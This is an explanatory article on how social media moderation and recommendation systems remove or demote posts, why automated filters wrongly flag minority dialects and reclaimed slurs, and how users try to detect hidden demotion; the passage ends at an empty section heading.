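# How users work around content moderation and recommendation systems, and whose posts are suppressed

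## How platforms decide what to remove, demote and recommend

Social media platforms use software to remove posts, limit how many people see them and choose which to recommend. Users who expect the software to penalise their posts change what they write. On TikTok, some creators write "le$bean" instead of "lesbian" because they expect an automated filter to penalise the word, even though TikTok's rules do not forbid it. Altered spellings, substitute words or symbols that users hope people will understand and automated moderation will miss are known as algospeak.

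Content moderation and recommendation systems both affect how many people see a post. Content moderation is the rules, software and human review a platform uses to decide whether a post stays up and who may see it. A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the posts shown to each user, usually by predicting engagement such as likes, comments and viewing time. A creator whose video gets 200 views instead of the usual 20,000 often cannot tell which one caused the drop.

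### One post's route through moderation

Suppose the creator spells the word normally and uploads a video about coming out, with "lesbian" in the caption. The platform first runs automated checks, including a classifier, a program that scores posts for categories such as hate speech or sexual content. It processes the caption and perhaps the sound and images, and might give this video 0.83 for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform acts only if the score is above a set threshold, so this video would go out as normal if the threshold were 0.9 but not if it were 0.8.

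A platform can set a different score threshold for each action. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and reduce the reach of some lower-scoring posts. A post that clears these checks can come up for review later if users report it. Risius and Blasiak point out in *What is shadowbanning?* that trolls can exploit the system by flagging content falsely. For removals, at least, reports now play a small part. According to TikTok's own enforcement figures, cited in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), of the videos TikTok removed worldwide between April and June 2026, it took down 99.5% before any user had reported them and 92.7% within a day of posting.

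Removal is the most visible outcome. A platform can also put a post behind a warning label or demote it, showing it to fewer people. It can exclude the post from recommendations, so that only followers and visitors to the creator's profile find it. TikTok also blocks or redirects some search terms and hashtags. The platform may also record a strike against the account, and enough strikes can lead to suspension. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that some suspensions are wrong.

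### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It is cheap to run and predictable, but changing even one character in a word can defeat it, so a list that contains "lesbian" misses "le$bean". A list also ignores context, so it treats an insult, a quotation of the insult and a complaint about it the same way.

To build a trained classifier, people label many posts as violating or acceptable, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its scores roughly reproduce their labels. The classifier can respond to combinations of words, so that "lesbian" beside "support group" scores differently from "lesbian" beside an explicit description. It can also catch a respelling if the training examples contained enough similar ones. But it reproduces the labellers' mistakes, and it goes out of date as people's language changes. The older tools at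 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had trouble with satire and with shifts in everyday speech, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, including slang. A platform can give such a model a written rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule. It can often revise the rule without collecting new labelled examples. Meta (2026) says that its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, while its newer ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt to code words, emoji meanings and the slang of niche subcultures.

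If a moderation model can decode "le$bean" as "lesbian", the spelling no longer protects the creator who uses it. The creator won't need that protection if the model can also recognise that a coming-out video is harmless, but will be worse off if it decodes the spelling and still misjudges the video. This could happen at Meta, whose models learn from the past decisions of human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Where those reviewers misjudged a community's speech, the models may repeat the mistake.

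### How much of this people still do

Automated systems carry out most of TikTok's video removals. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025, and that automated systems detected and took down 152.6 million of them (87%). In the next quarter, they took down 178.0 million of 184.0 million (97%). In the quarter after that, automated systems detected 97.4% of violations, according to allAfrica. The ten-point rise between the first two quarters is large enough that a change in counting may explain part of it.

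The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation data, which provide a stricter measure: the share of removals that no person reviewed. Global Dating Insights put this share at 93.8% for TikTok in the second half of 2025, counting comments, adverts and product listings as well as videos. It was 94.1% in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The number of TikTok moderators covering the EU has fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. TikTok was still replacing moderators with AI in November 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

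Meta is also giving language models work that its classifiers used to pass on to people. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described the replacement tools as built on large language models. According to heise, these models have already replaced half of the company's human review requests, and Meta wants them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. People still make what Meta calls the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

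In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, but Meta did not include the reviewers' own error rate in the claim. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong; if reviewers get 30 wrong, the models get about 26 wrong. An insider cited by The Decoder says the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that oversight is insufficient for such a fast rollout. Both accounts can be true, because models that make fewer errors than reviewers on average can still make many. The average also doesn't show whose posts those errors affect.

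### Demotion and plain low reach

A recommendation system has to pick a handful of posts for each user from the millions available. A typical system first does a quick pass to narrow the pool to perhaps a few hundred candidates, drawn from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users enjoyed. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or finish watching each candidate. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

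With invented numbers, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, and the model gives the coming-out video a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share:

(1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.30

Demotion can enter this calculation as one more multiplier. If the platform halves the score of anything it classes as borderline, the video's score drops to 0.15. A dull video with half the predicted engagement and no demotion also scores 0.15. The two rank side by side, and both creators see the same disappointing view count.

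The two cases differ in whether the platform has judged the post against a rule. In the first case it has, so it could tell the creator and reverse the judgement on appeal. In the second, the software has only forecast that viewers will not care much about the post, so there is no judgement to appeal against. The company is still responsible for the weights and for the quality of the forecast, which can be worse for a small community's posts. Anyone who claims that a platform suppresses a group's posts needs to say which case they mean, because low view counts alone are consistent with both. Demotion may also lower the forecasts for an account's later posts, because a demoted post collects fewer likes and the system then has less evidence that people enjoy the account.

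Shadowbanning means demoting or hiding a post or account without telling its owner. Risius and Blasiak trace the word to 2001, when it meant making someone's posts in an online forum invisible to everyone but their author. Much of the public dispute over whether shadowbanning exists comes from this older meaning. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter have generally denied the practice, typically with the 2001 meaning in mind, while most platforms admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Facebook and Instagram were the first large platforms to acknowledge this, in 2018, for "borderline" posts that come close to breaking a rule. YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok announced similar policies later. Twitter, now called X, labels some of the posts it restricts.

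When users complain of a shadowban, platforms have blamed technical glitches, chance or the users' own failure to make engaging posts. The last explanation must often be correct, since most posts get little attention on any platform, but creators can't see the multiplier and so can't tell whether a post was demoted. According to Risius and Blasiak, platforms also have a motive to prefer demotion to removal, because it avoids an outcry over censorship and lets the company go on earning money from the content.

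### Why an accurate filter flags so many harmless posts

A false positive is a harmless post that a filter flags as a violation. The number of false positives depends on the filter's accuracy and, heavily, on how rare violations are.

When harmless posts far outnumber violations, a filter that wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless ones can still flag more of them than violations. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a filter that catches 90% of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless posts will flag 9,000 violations and 19,800 harmless posts. About 69% of the flagged posts are then harmless. For most flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag fewer than about 0.9% of harmless posts.

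The 2% in this example is the false positive rate, the share of all harmless posts that the filter wrongly flags. The 69% is the share of flags that are wrong. A platform can quote a low figure for one while the other is high.

Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer harmless posts but miss more violations. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for the same filter. At the higher threshold it catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts, while at the lower one it catches 97% and wrongly flags 6%.

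| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 41% |
| As in the example | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| Lower | 9,700 | 300 | 59,400 | 86% |

The bottom row has 700 more violations caught than the middle row, and 39,600 more harmless posts flagged. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the violation and the penalty. Many people would accept it for child abuse images, at least if a human reviewer checks the flags, but hardly anyone would for mild profanity. A platform that regards demotion as a light penalty has a reason to set a low threshold for it, and a low threshold flags more harmless posts.

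Meta publicly made a similar trade-off in January 2025, when it stopped scanning automatically for every kind of violation and focused on severe ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the wider scanning had caused "too many mistakes". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that mistaken takedowns and overall removals then fell.

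Real violations can be much rarer than 1%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, which Meta estimates from views, not posts. If 0.15% of the million posts broke the rules and the filter stayed the same, about 94% of its flags would be wrong. The measured rate of violations also depends on human labels. Meta's figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after the company changed how it trained its reviewers.

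The filters that remove posts, however, must have a false positive rate well below 2%. TikTok removed 188.3 million of 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or about 0.45%, so even if every removal had been a mistake, the false positive rate could not have been much above 0.45%. The share of removals that were wrong is harder to estimate. TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals that quarter, equal to 3.3% of removals, down from 4.8% in each of the previous two quarters. TikTok (2026) presents this rate of under 5% as a measure of its accuracy, but it is closer to a minimum error rate, because it leaves out mistaken removals that creators never appealed.

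Meta's headline figure has a different weakness, which is that it counts mistakes as a share of all content rather than of removals. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A platform that removed 0.4% of all content and got nearly a quarter of those removals wrong could report the same figure. People produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so 0.1% is hundreds of millions of posts. Neither company's figure covers demotion, which users often aren't told about and so can't appeal, leaving no appeals to count.

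The false positive rate is the more useful number for comparing groups, because it measures how often posts that break no rule are flagged. Small differences in this rate add up for people who post often. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who uploads 200 harmless videos a year has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful flag, if the errors are independent. At 0.2%, the chance is 33%. If the filter repeatedly flags the same harmless word or phrase, the errors are not independent, and they are concentrated among the people who use it.

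## Why automated filters misread minority speech

The false-positive gap is the difference between the rates at which a filter wrongly flags two groups' harmless posts. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless posts and 4% of group B's, the gap is 2 percentage points, and a harmless post from group B is twice as likely to be flagged. This can happen even when the platform applies the same threshold to everyone and does not know who belongs to which group. It is an example of disparate impact, in which a rule or system burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

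To measure the gap in wrongful flags between groups, researchers need to know which posts are harmless. If a filter flags 3% of all group A's posts and 5% of all group B's, group B may be getting more wrongful flags or may be breaking the rules more often. Researchers usually settle the question with human labels. But filters learn from human labels too, so the labels used to test a filter can have the same bias as the labels used to train it.

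### Labellers who do not know the dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in which "She at the library studying" is an ordinary sentence. Many African Americans use it at least some of the time. A filter has a dialect bias if it tends to score a dialect as more offensive than standard speech with the same meaning. Perspective API, a widely used service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

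Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used this pair to introduce a larger test. They examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which paid crowdworkers had labelled and researchers often used to train filters. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned which words go with which neighbourhoods from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English, the more likely the crowdworkers were to have labelled it "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or "abusive" (0.35 in the larger).

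Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave tweets a label that the crowdworkers had not.

| Collection and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller: "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller: "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Larger: "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger: "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The gap for "offensive" is 37 points. For "hate speech" in the same collection the gap is reversed, so a platform that acted only on that label might not reproduce the main result. The rates are also very high, partly because the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, and crowdworkers labelled 77% of the tweets it found offensive. Errors are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so where they wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the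 classification is counted as correct.

The classifiers gave similar results on tweets outside the collections. In a set of 56 million, the one trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

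Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the pattern depended on the choice of training data. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five labelled Twitter collections. They ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled African American English and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave the negative label to the first group's tweets at 1.1 to 2.7 times the rate for the second group's. One comparison showed no difference. In the other, a "racism" label that the classifier rarely used was applied at a higher rate to the second group's tweets.

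Davidson and colleagues trained one of the five classifiers on the 25,000-tweet collection. It labelled 4.9% of ordinary tweets resembling African American English as hate speech, against 1.9% of the others, although within the collection the tweets resembling African American English were less likely to carry that label. Vocabulary explains some of the difference. A reclaimed form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the tweets resembling African American English and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

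Labellers rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive less often when they were told the dialect or prompted to think about the author's race. Sap and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Some saw only the text, some also saw its estimated dialect (dialect priming), and some were prompted to consider the author's likely race (race priming). For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of ratings based on the text alone said the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the race prompt. Only the race prompt made a clear difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

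The text was the same in every condition, so part of the offence must have come from what the workers didn't know. Some of the drop may also have come from workers softening their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced once they were told an author's race. Three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that an "offensive" label depends on the instructions as well as the tweet, but it can't show which set of ratings was correct.

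Labellers' beliefs also affect what they call toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 follow-up led by Sap, in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their labels would flag more posts by Black users and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

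The bias has outlasted the classifiers of 2019. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, an older but popular open model. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English. He treated every tweet as harmless, which some surely were not. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six newer models, all large language models, and found that they favored continuing a text in standard English even when the text so far was in African American English. This preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The study tested writing rather than moderation, so it is only indirect evidence about what these models would flag.

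### Words that name a group

A classifier can also learn to treat words that merely name a group as signs of abuse, because abusive comments so often mention frequent targets of abuse. Consider a hypothetical training set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive. If "gay" appears in 50 of the abusive comments and 45 of the 9,000 harmless ones, then 53% of the comments containing the word are abusive, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier trained on this data would tend to give comments containing the word a higher abuse score.

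Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that Perspective API, which was trained on discussion pages from Wikipedia, gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", according to Davidson and colleagues. This fault, called identity-term bias, can occur without any dialect or slang. Ghimire gives a pair of sentences in which a man points a gun at a woman. The sentence with "Christian guy" scored 0.68, and the one with "Muslim guy" scored 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second, even though its rule mentions neither religion.

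The way researchers collect abusive posts can make this worse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones in one widely used dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset partly learns what that person tended to write about.

Deleting group names from a filter's vocabulary would reduce its correct flags along with its wrongful ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual list of offensive words on sentences from HateCheck, a published set of test cases for hate speech filters. The list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences that resemble hate. It also caught some hateful sentences that contain no slur or swear word, largely because those sentences included "gay" or "black", which are both on the list.

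### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. "Queer" is the most fully reclaimed example. HateCheck includes both "We fought hard for queer rights" and a hostile sentence with the same word. In 2021 it tested four models, two of them commercial, and they judged only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses correctly. The same models handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues infer that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, filters can learn that a rude word is sometimes harmless, but only from examples, and most of those examples come from the majority.

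Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied the problem among transgender and non-binary people. They started with tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked out tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt, and replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates. They then filled each blank with various slurs to produce several hundred test posts. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

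Dorn and colleagues compared five models with these judgements. Two were toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, and three were language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They reported results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

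On posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, no model scored above 0.24 out of a possible 1, even with worked examples in its instructions. Without those examples, GPT-3.5 flagged 93% of the harmful posts, but about 19 of every 20 posts it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.05).

The published rates imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts in that subset were harmful, and any filter's precision falls when violations are rare. But the rates also imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts, which is a very poor result. Dorn and colleagues chose source tweets that Detoxify already scored as highly toxic, so the test shows how models behave where a filter is known to struggle, not on typical posts. All five models are also old by now.

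Newer filters still flag harmless posts. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a 2025 family of language models built to screen text for safety. Its smallest version flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in HateCheck and about 65% of counter-speech, which is posts that quote or mention hate to oppose it.

### The author a text filter cannot see

Dorn's annotators called 15.5% of the posts harmful when they imagined an author from the targeted group, and 82.4% when they imagined an outsider. For most of these posts, whether they are harmful depends on who wrote them. A filter that uses only the text has to score such a post the same for both authors, so it will be wrong about one of them, and more text-only training data can't fix this.

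When Dorn and colleagues told the three older language models that a post's author belonged to the group, performance barely improved. When they also added worked examples and explanations, LLaMA 2 reached an F1 score of 0.53 across all posts by in-group authors, while Mistral got slightly worse.

Larger models are better at taking context into account. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o considered the author's race when it judged reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did. Thomas Davidson, who also led the 2019 study, ran a broader set of experiments for *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*. He gave several models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in their slurs, the author's demographics and other details. The larger, more advanced models came close to the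 judgements of 1,854 human participants, although biases tied to particular words and groups remained.

This is the best evidence that the older findings are not permanent. But the simulated posts displayed the author's identity, which a platform often doesn't know. The platform could guess it from photographs, contacts and past posts, but moderating fairly this way would require keeping a record of who is gay or Black. An outsider could also fake these signals.

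Filters that take into account which group is being discussed can also apply different standards to different groups. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven AI systems on 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups. PsyPost reported that for several of the language models, the threshold for hate speech varied by group. A mildly negative remark about one group might be flagged, while a remark about another might have to be much more aggressive.

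### Languages the filter barely knows

Sabadin and colleagues ran their test on sentences in eleven languages, all written or checked by native speakers. They measured how often a system flagged harmless sentences that look like hate, and how often it missed hateful sentences that contain no slur, swear word or open insult. The table shows the results for a larger version of Qwen3Guard and for PolyGuard, another 2025 model, in English and in the two languages where the models did worst.

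| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The false-positive gap can mislead without the miss rate. Qwen3Guard has its lowest false-positive rate for Hindi speakers because it recognises so little of what they write. It flags few of their harmless sentences, but it also misses more than three quarters of the hateful ones. The word list has its Hindi entries in Hindi script, so it flagged none of the sentences in Latin letters, whether harmless or hateful.

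Some difference in measured error rates between languages would turn up by chance. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 sentences in each, the best and worst results would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Qwen3Guard's rate of missed hate is 55 and 69 points higher in its two worst languages than in English.

Larger models have so far widened the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the larger one, the figure rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. PolyGuard did no better in Arabic or Hindi, although it was trained on both. Meta says its newer systems work in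 languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that doesn't show how well they work in each.

The absolute error rates need some caution because HateCheck's sentences are hard on purpose, and developers designed the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to find hate speech on social media. Two of the three authors also work for a company that builds online safety systems. But native speakers did much better on the same sentences, averaging about 86% correct in Arabic and 92% in Hindi across the two sets.

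### Why asking the community does not settle it

If labellers misjudge speech they don't know, the obvious remedy is to hire labellers who do. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether members of a community broadly agree with one another, as this remedy requires.

The researchers collected about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur they call the f-word, or the b-word, and selected 100 texts for each slur. They recruited annotators through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and 21 people completed the task, each labelling texts that contained a slur aimed at their own community. For every text, the annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if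 its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not. Seven of the annotators gave interviews afterwards.

Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is complete agreement, 0 is the level expected from random answers, and researchers regard 0.80 as high. Overall agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Agreement did not exceed 0.33 on any question for any slur. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a text by a member of the group, the question a platform most needs answered.

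The interviews suggest some reasons. One trans annotator did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where the words had different histories. Two annotators read the same post about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways, because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Members of a group can also recognise that a slur is meant kindly and still dislike it. In an experiment covered by PsyPost, recordings of slurs upset listeners even when the setting implied playful or supportive use.

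A training label usually records only one verdict, which is a problem for platforms when a community is divided. Suppose 60% of a community would keep a post and 40% would remove it. A random panel of three members would vote to remove it about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A much larger panel would nearly always vote to keep the post. That would make the label stable, but it would still omit the view of the 40%, so the classifier would not learn that anyone disagreed.

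Twenty-one annotators are enough to show that shared identity doesn't guarantee agreement, since that takes only one clear counterexample. The sample can't establish how much Black or queer Americans at large disagree, and Chance and colleagues don't claim it does. All the annotators came from AI networks, and between six and nine people judged each slur. They saw short posts without context, some of which nobody could have interpreted with confidence. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. This may partly explain why alpha was slightly negative on the question of reporting outsiders who use the n-word.

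Dorn's annotators, by contrast, agreed strongly. When a post's author belonged to the targeted group, they gave the same answer 83% of the time and scored 0.80 on a similar scale. They had a long written definition of harm, and their posts came from tweets already selected as probably free of contempt. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people what they themselves would want reported. It seems community labellers can be consistent if someone first decides for them what counts as harm, but the community disagrees about that decision.

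Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API. For each text, they measured the distance between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective's score for "identity attack". For the n-word, the average distance was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. With only six people judging each text, random variation alone can produce a distance of around 0.15, so Perspective matched the outsider reading about as closely as the test could detect. It never scored a text containing the n-word below 0.40. For the f-word, the distances were 0.31 and 0.30, so Perspective matched neither reading well. One of its largest errors was on a post about smoking that used the word as British slang for cigarettes. Perspective did best on the b-word, with distances of 0.18 and 0.22. Disagreement within a community doesn't excuse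 the filter, because annotators who disagreed with one another still judged a Black author's use of the n-word far less harshly than Perspective did.

### Communities that want more removed

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found that minority participants favoured removing comments more often than others did, even though automated filters misread minority speech. They analysed about 500,000 ratings in which 16,221 Americans judged comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. By comparing people who had rated the same comment, and adjusting for age, education and politics, they estimated how likely each group was to say that it should be removed. The figure was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) participants and 31% for others. It was highest for Asian participants, at 39%, followed by Black participants at 35% and Hispanic participants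 at 33%, and was lower for white participants than for any of these three groups.

The differences are modest, and participants judged other people's comments, from a collection chosen to include many toxic and disputed ones. A Black user can want more of those comments taken down and still want their own posts using the n-word left alone.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 participants and calculated how much it would reduce the toxicity each group perceived. When they raised the share of men on the team from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team that mirrored the US population, Black and LGB users still got the least protection, because their standards differed from the majority's and the majority made most of the decisions. Chen and Lee don't present these figures as estimates for any real platform, but the figures do show a second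 weakness in the community remedy. Even if the members of a small group agreed perfectly, the majority would outvote them in a pool that represents everyone in proportion.

Filters can also fail the same group in two ways, by flagging harmless posts and by missing harmful ones. In Dorn's test, Perspective API and Detoxify flagged many harmless posts by in-group authors, yet caught fewer than half of the harmful ones by outsiders. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services flagged reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people too readily, and missed veiled hate against the same people. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the filter has to get better at telling harmless posts from abuse.

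### From a laboratory score to a platform's decision

Most of this evidence comes from researchers running models on test sentences. A platform might reasonably answer that it doesn't use those models, thresholds or sentences, and it would be right about the size of the errors. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 17.9% of all tweets not labelled "offensive", about forty times the share of videos that TikTok removes for any reason.

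A stricter threshold for flagging posts narrows the gap between groups' false-flag rates in percentage points, but it may increase the ratio between them. Suppose scores for harmless posts follow bell curves with the same spread in groups A and B, and B's average is half a standard deviation higher. At a threshold 1.5 standard deviations above A's average, the filter wrongly flags 6.7% of A's harmless posts and 15.9% of B's, or 2.4 times the rate. At 3 standard deviations, it flags 0.13% and 0.62%, or 4.6 times the rate. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so the specific ratios mean little, but the example shows why a low overall error rate doesn't prove equal treatment. Ghimire found more flags for African American English at every threshold he tried except the two extremes.

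Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to moderation services that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw offer to other companies, which also weakens the objection that researchers test the wrong models. All of the services had trouble with reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and veiled hate, and they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest. Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching called it "highly likely" that they use or are seriously considering systems like the seven he tested.

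Human reviewers could catch some of the errors before they affect users. But about 94% of TikTok's removals in the EU get no human review, and a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may repeat the crowdworkers' mistake. The laboratory results therefore give good reason to expect a gap on real platforms, but they don't measure its size. Estimating that requires evidence from the platforms, such as records of whose posts they removed and whether those posts broke a rule.

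## How users and researchers detect hidden demotion

A creator who wants to prove that a platform demoted a post needs to know how many views the post would otherwise have had. The platform can estimate this by demoting the post for only a random subset of users, but outsiders have to infer it from what they can see.

### Ordinary reasons for a fall in reach

X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* lists several causes of low reach, including rule violations, experiments, technical faults, spam detection, and other users muting or blocking the author.

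Ranking can also lower a post's reach. When several posts by one author compete for places in the same feed, X gives the first its full score, the second 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of code that X published in August 2026. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, so the third post keeps about 33% of its score for a non-follower (0.4375 × 0.75). A creator who starts posting more often could see views per post fall even though X doesn't object to any of the posts.

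Users can't see which of these causes applies, so they form folk theories, their own explanations of how a platform's system works. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), TikTok users often call both the recommendation system and the moderation systems "the algorithm". A complaint that "the algorithm" suppresses posts containing the word "lesbian" could therefore be about either system.

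### What users can test for themselves

In a representative 2022 US survey, users most often diagnosed their own shadowban by a fall in engagement (44%) or by checking from a second account (42%). Ibrahim and Girmay cite these figures in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) and argue that comparing view counts is often misleading.

Creators tend to look for a cause after an unusually bad post, when the next post will usually do better whatever they change. A creator who has just switched from "lesbian" to "le$bean" may then credit the new spelling for the improvement.

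Searching from a second account is a better test for some kinds of hiding. If a search for an account's exact username doesn't return it, something has removed it from the results. But the second account's settings may be responsible, since X's safe search leaves out sensitive posts and anything from accounts the searcher has muted. The result can also depend on whether the second account follows the creator. JOPR counts 26 visibility checks that X applies only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so a post can appear normally to a follower while X keeps it out of strangers' feeds.

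Posting from a new account is a poor test for hidden demotion. X says it may limit an account's reach while it checks that a real person runs the account.

Reposting with one word changed comes closest to an experiment, but a single pair of posts is weak evidence. Suppose a word halves a post's views, and two comparable posts by the same creator typically differ by a factor of 2.6 for other reasons. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the version without the word will do better in about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% if the word had no effect. The creator would need roughly 35 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the penalty at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would also need to choose at random which version to post first, because followers will already have seen the video by the second upload, and the platform may treat that upload as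 a duplicate.

### Pooling results

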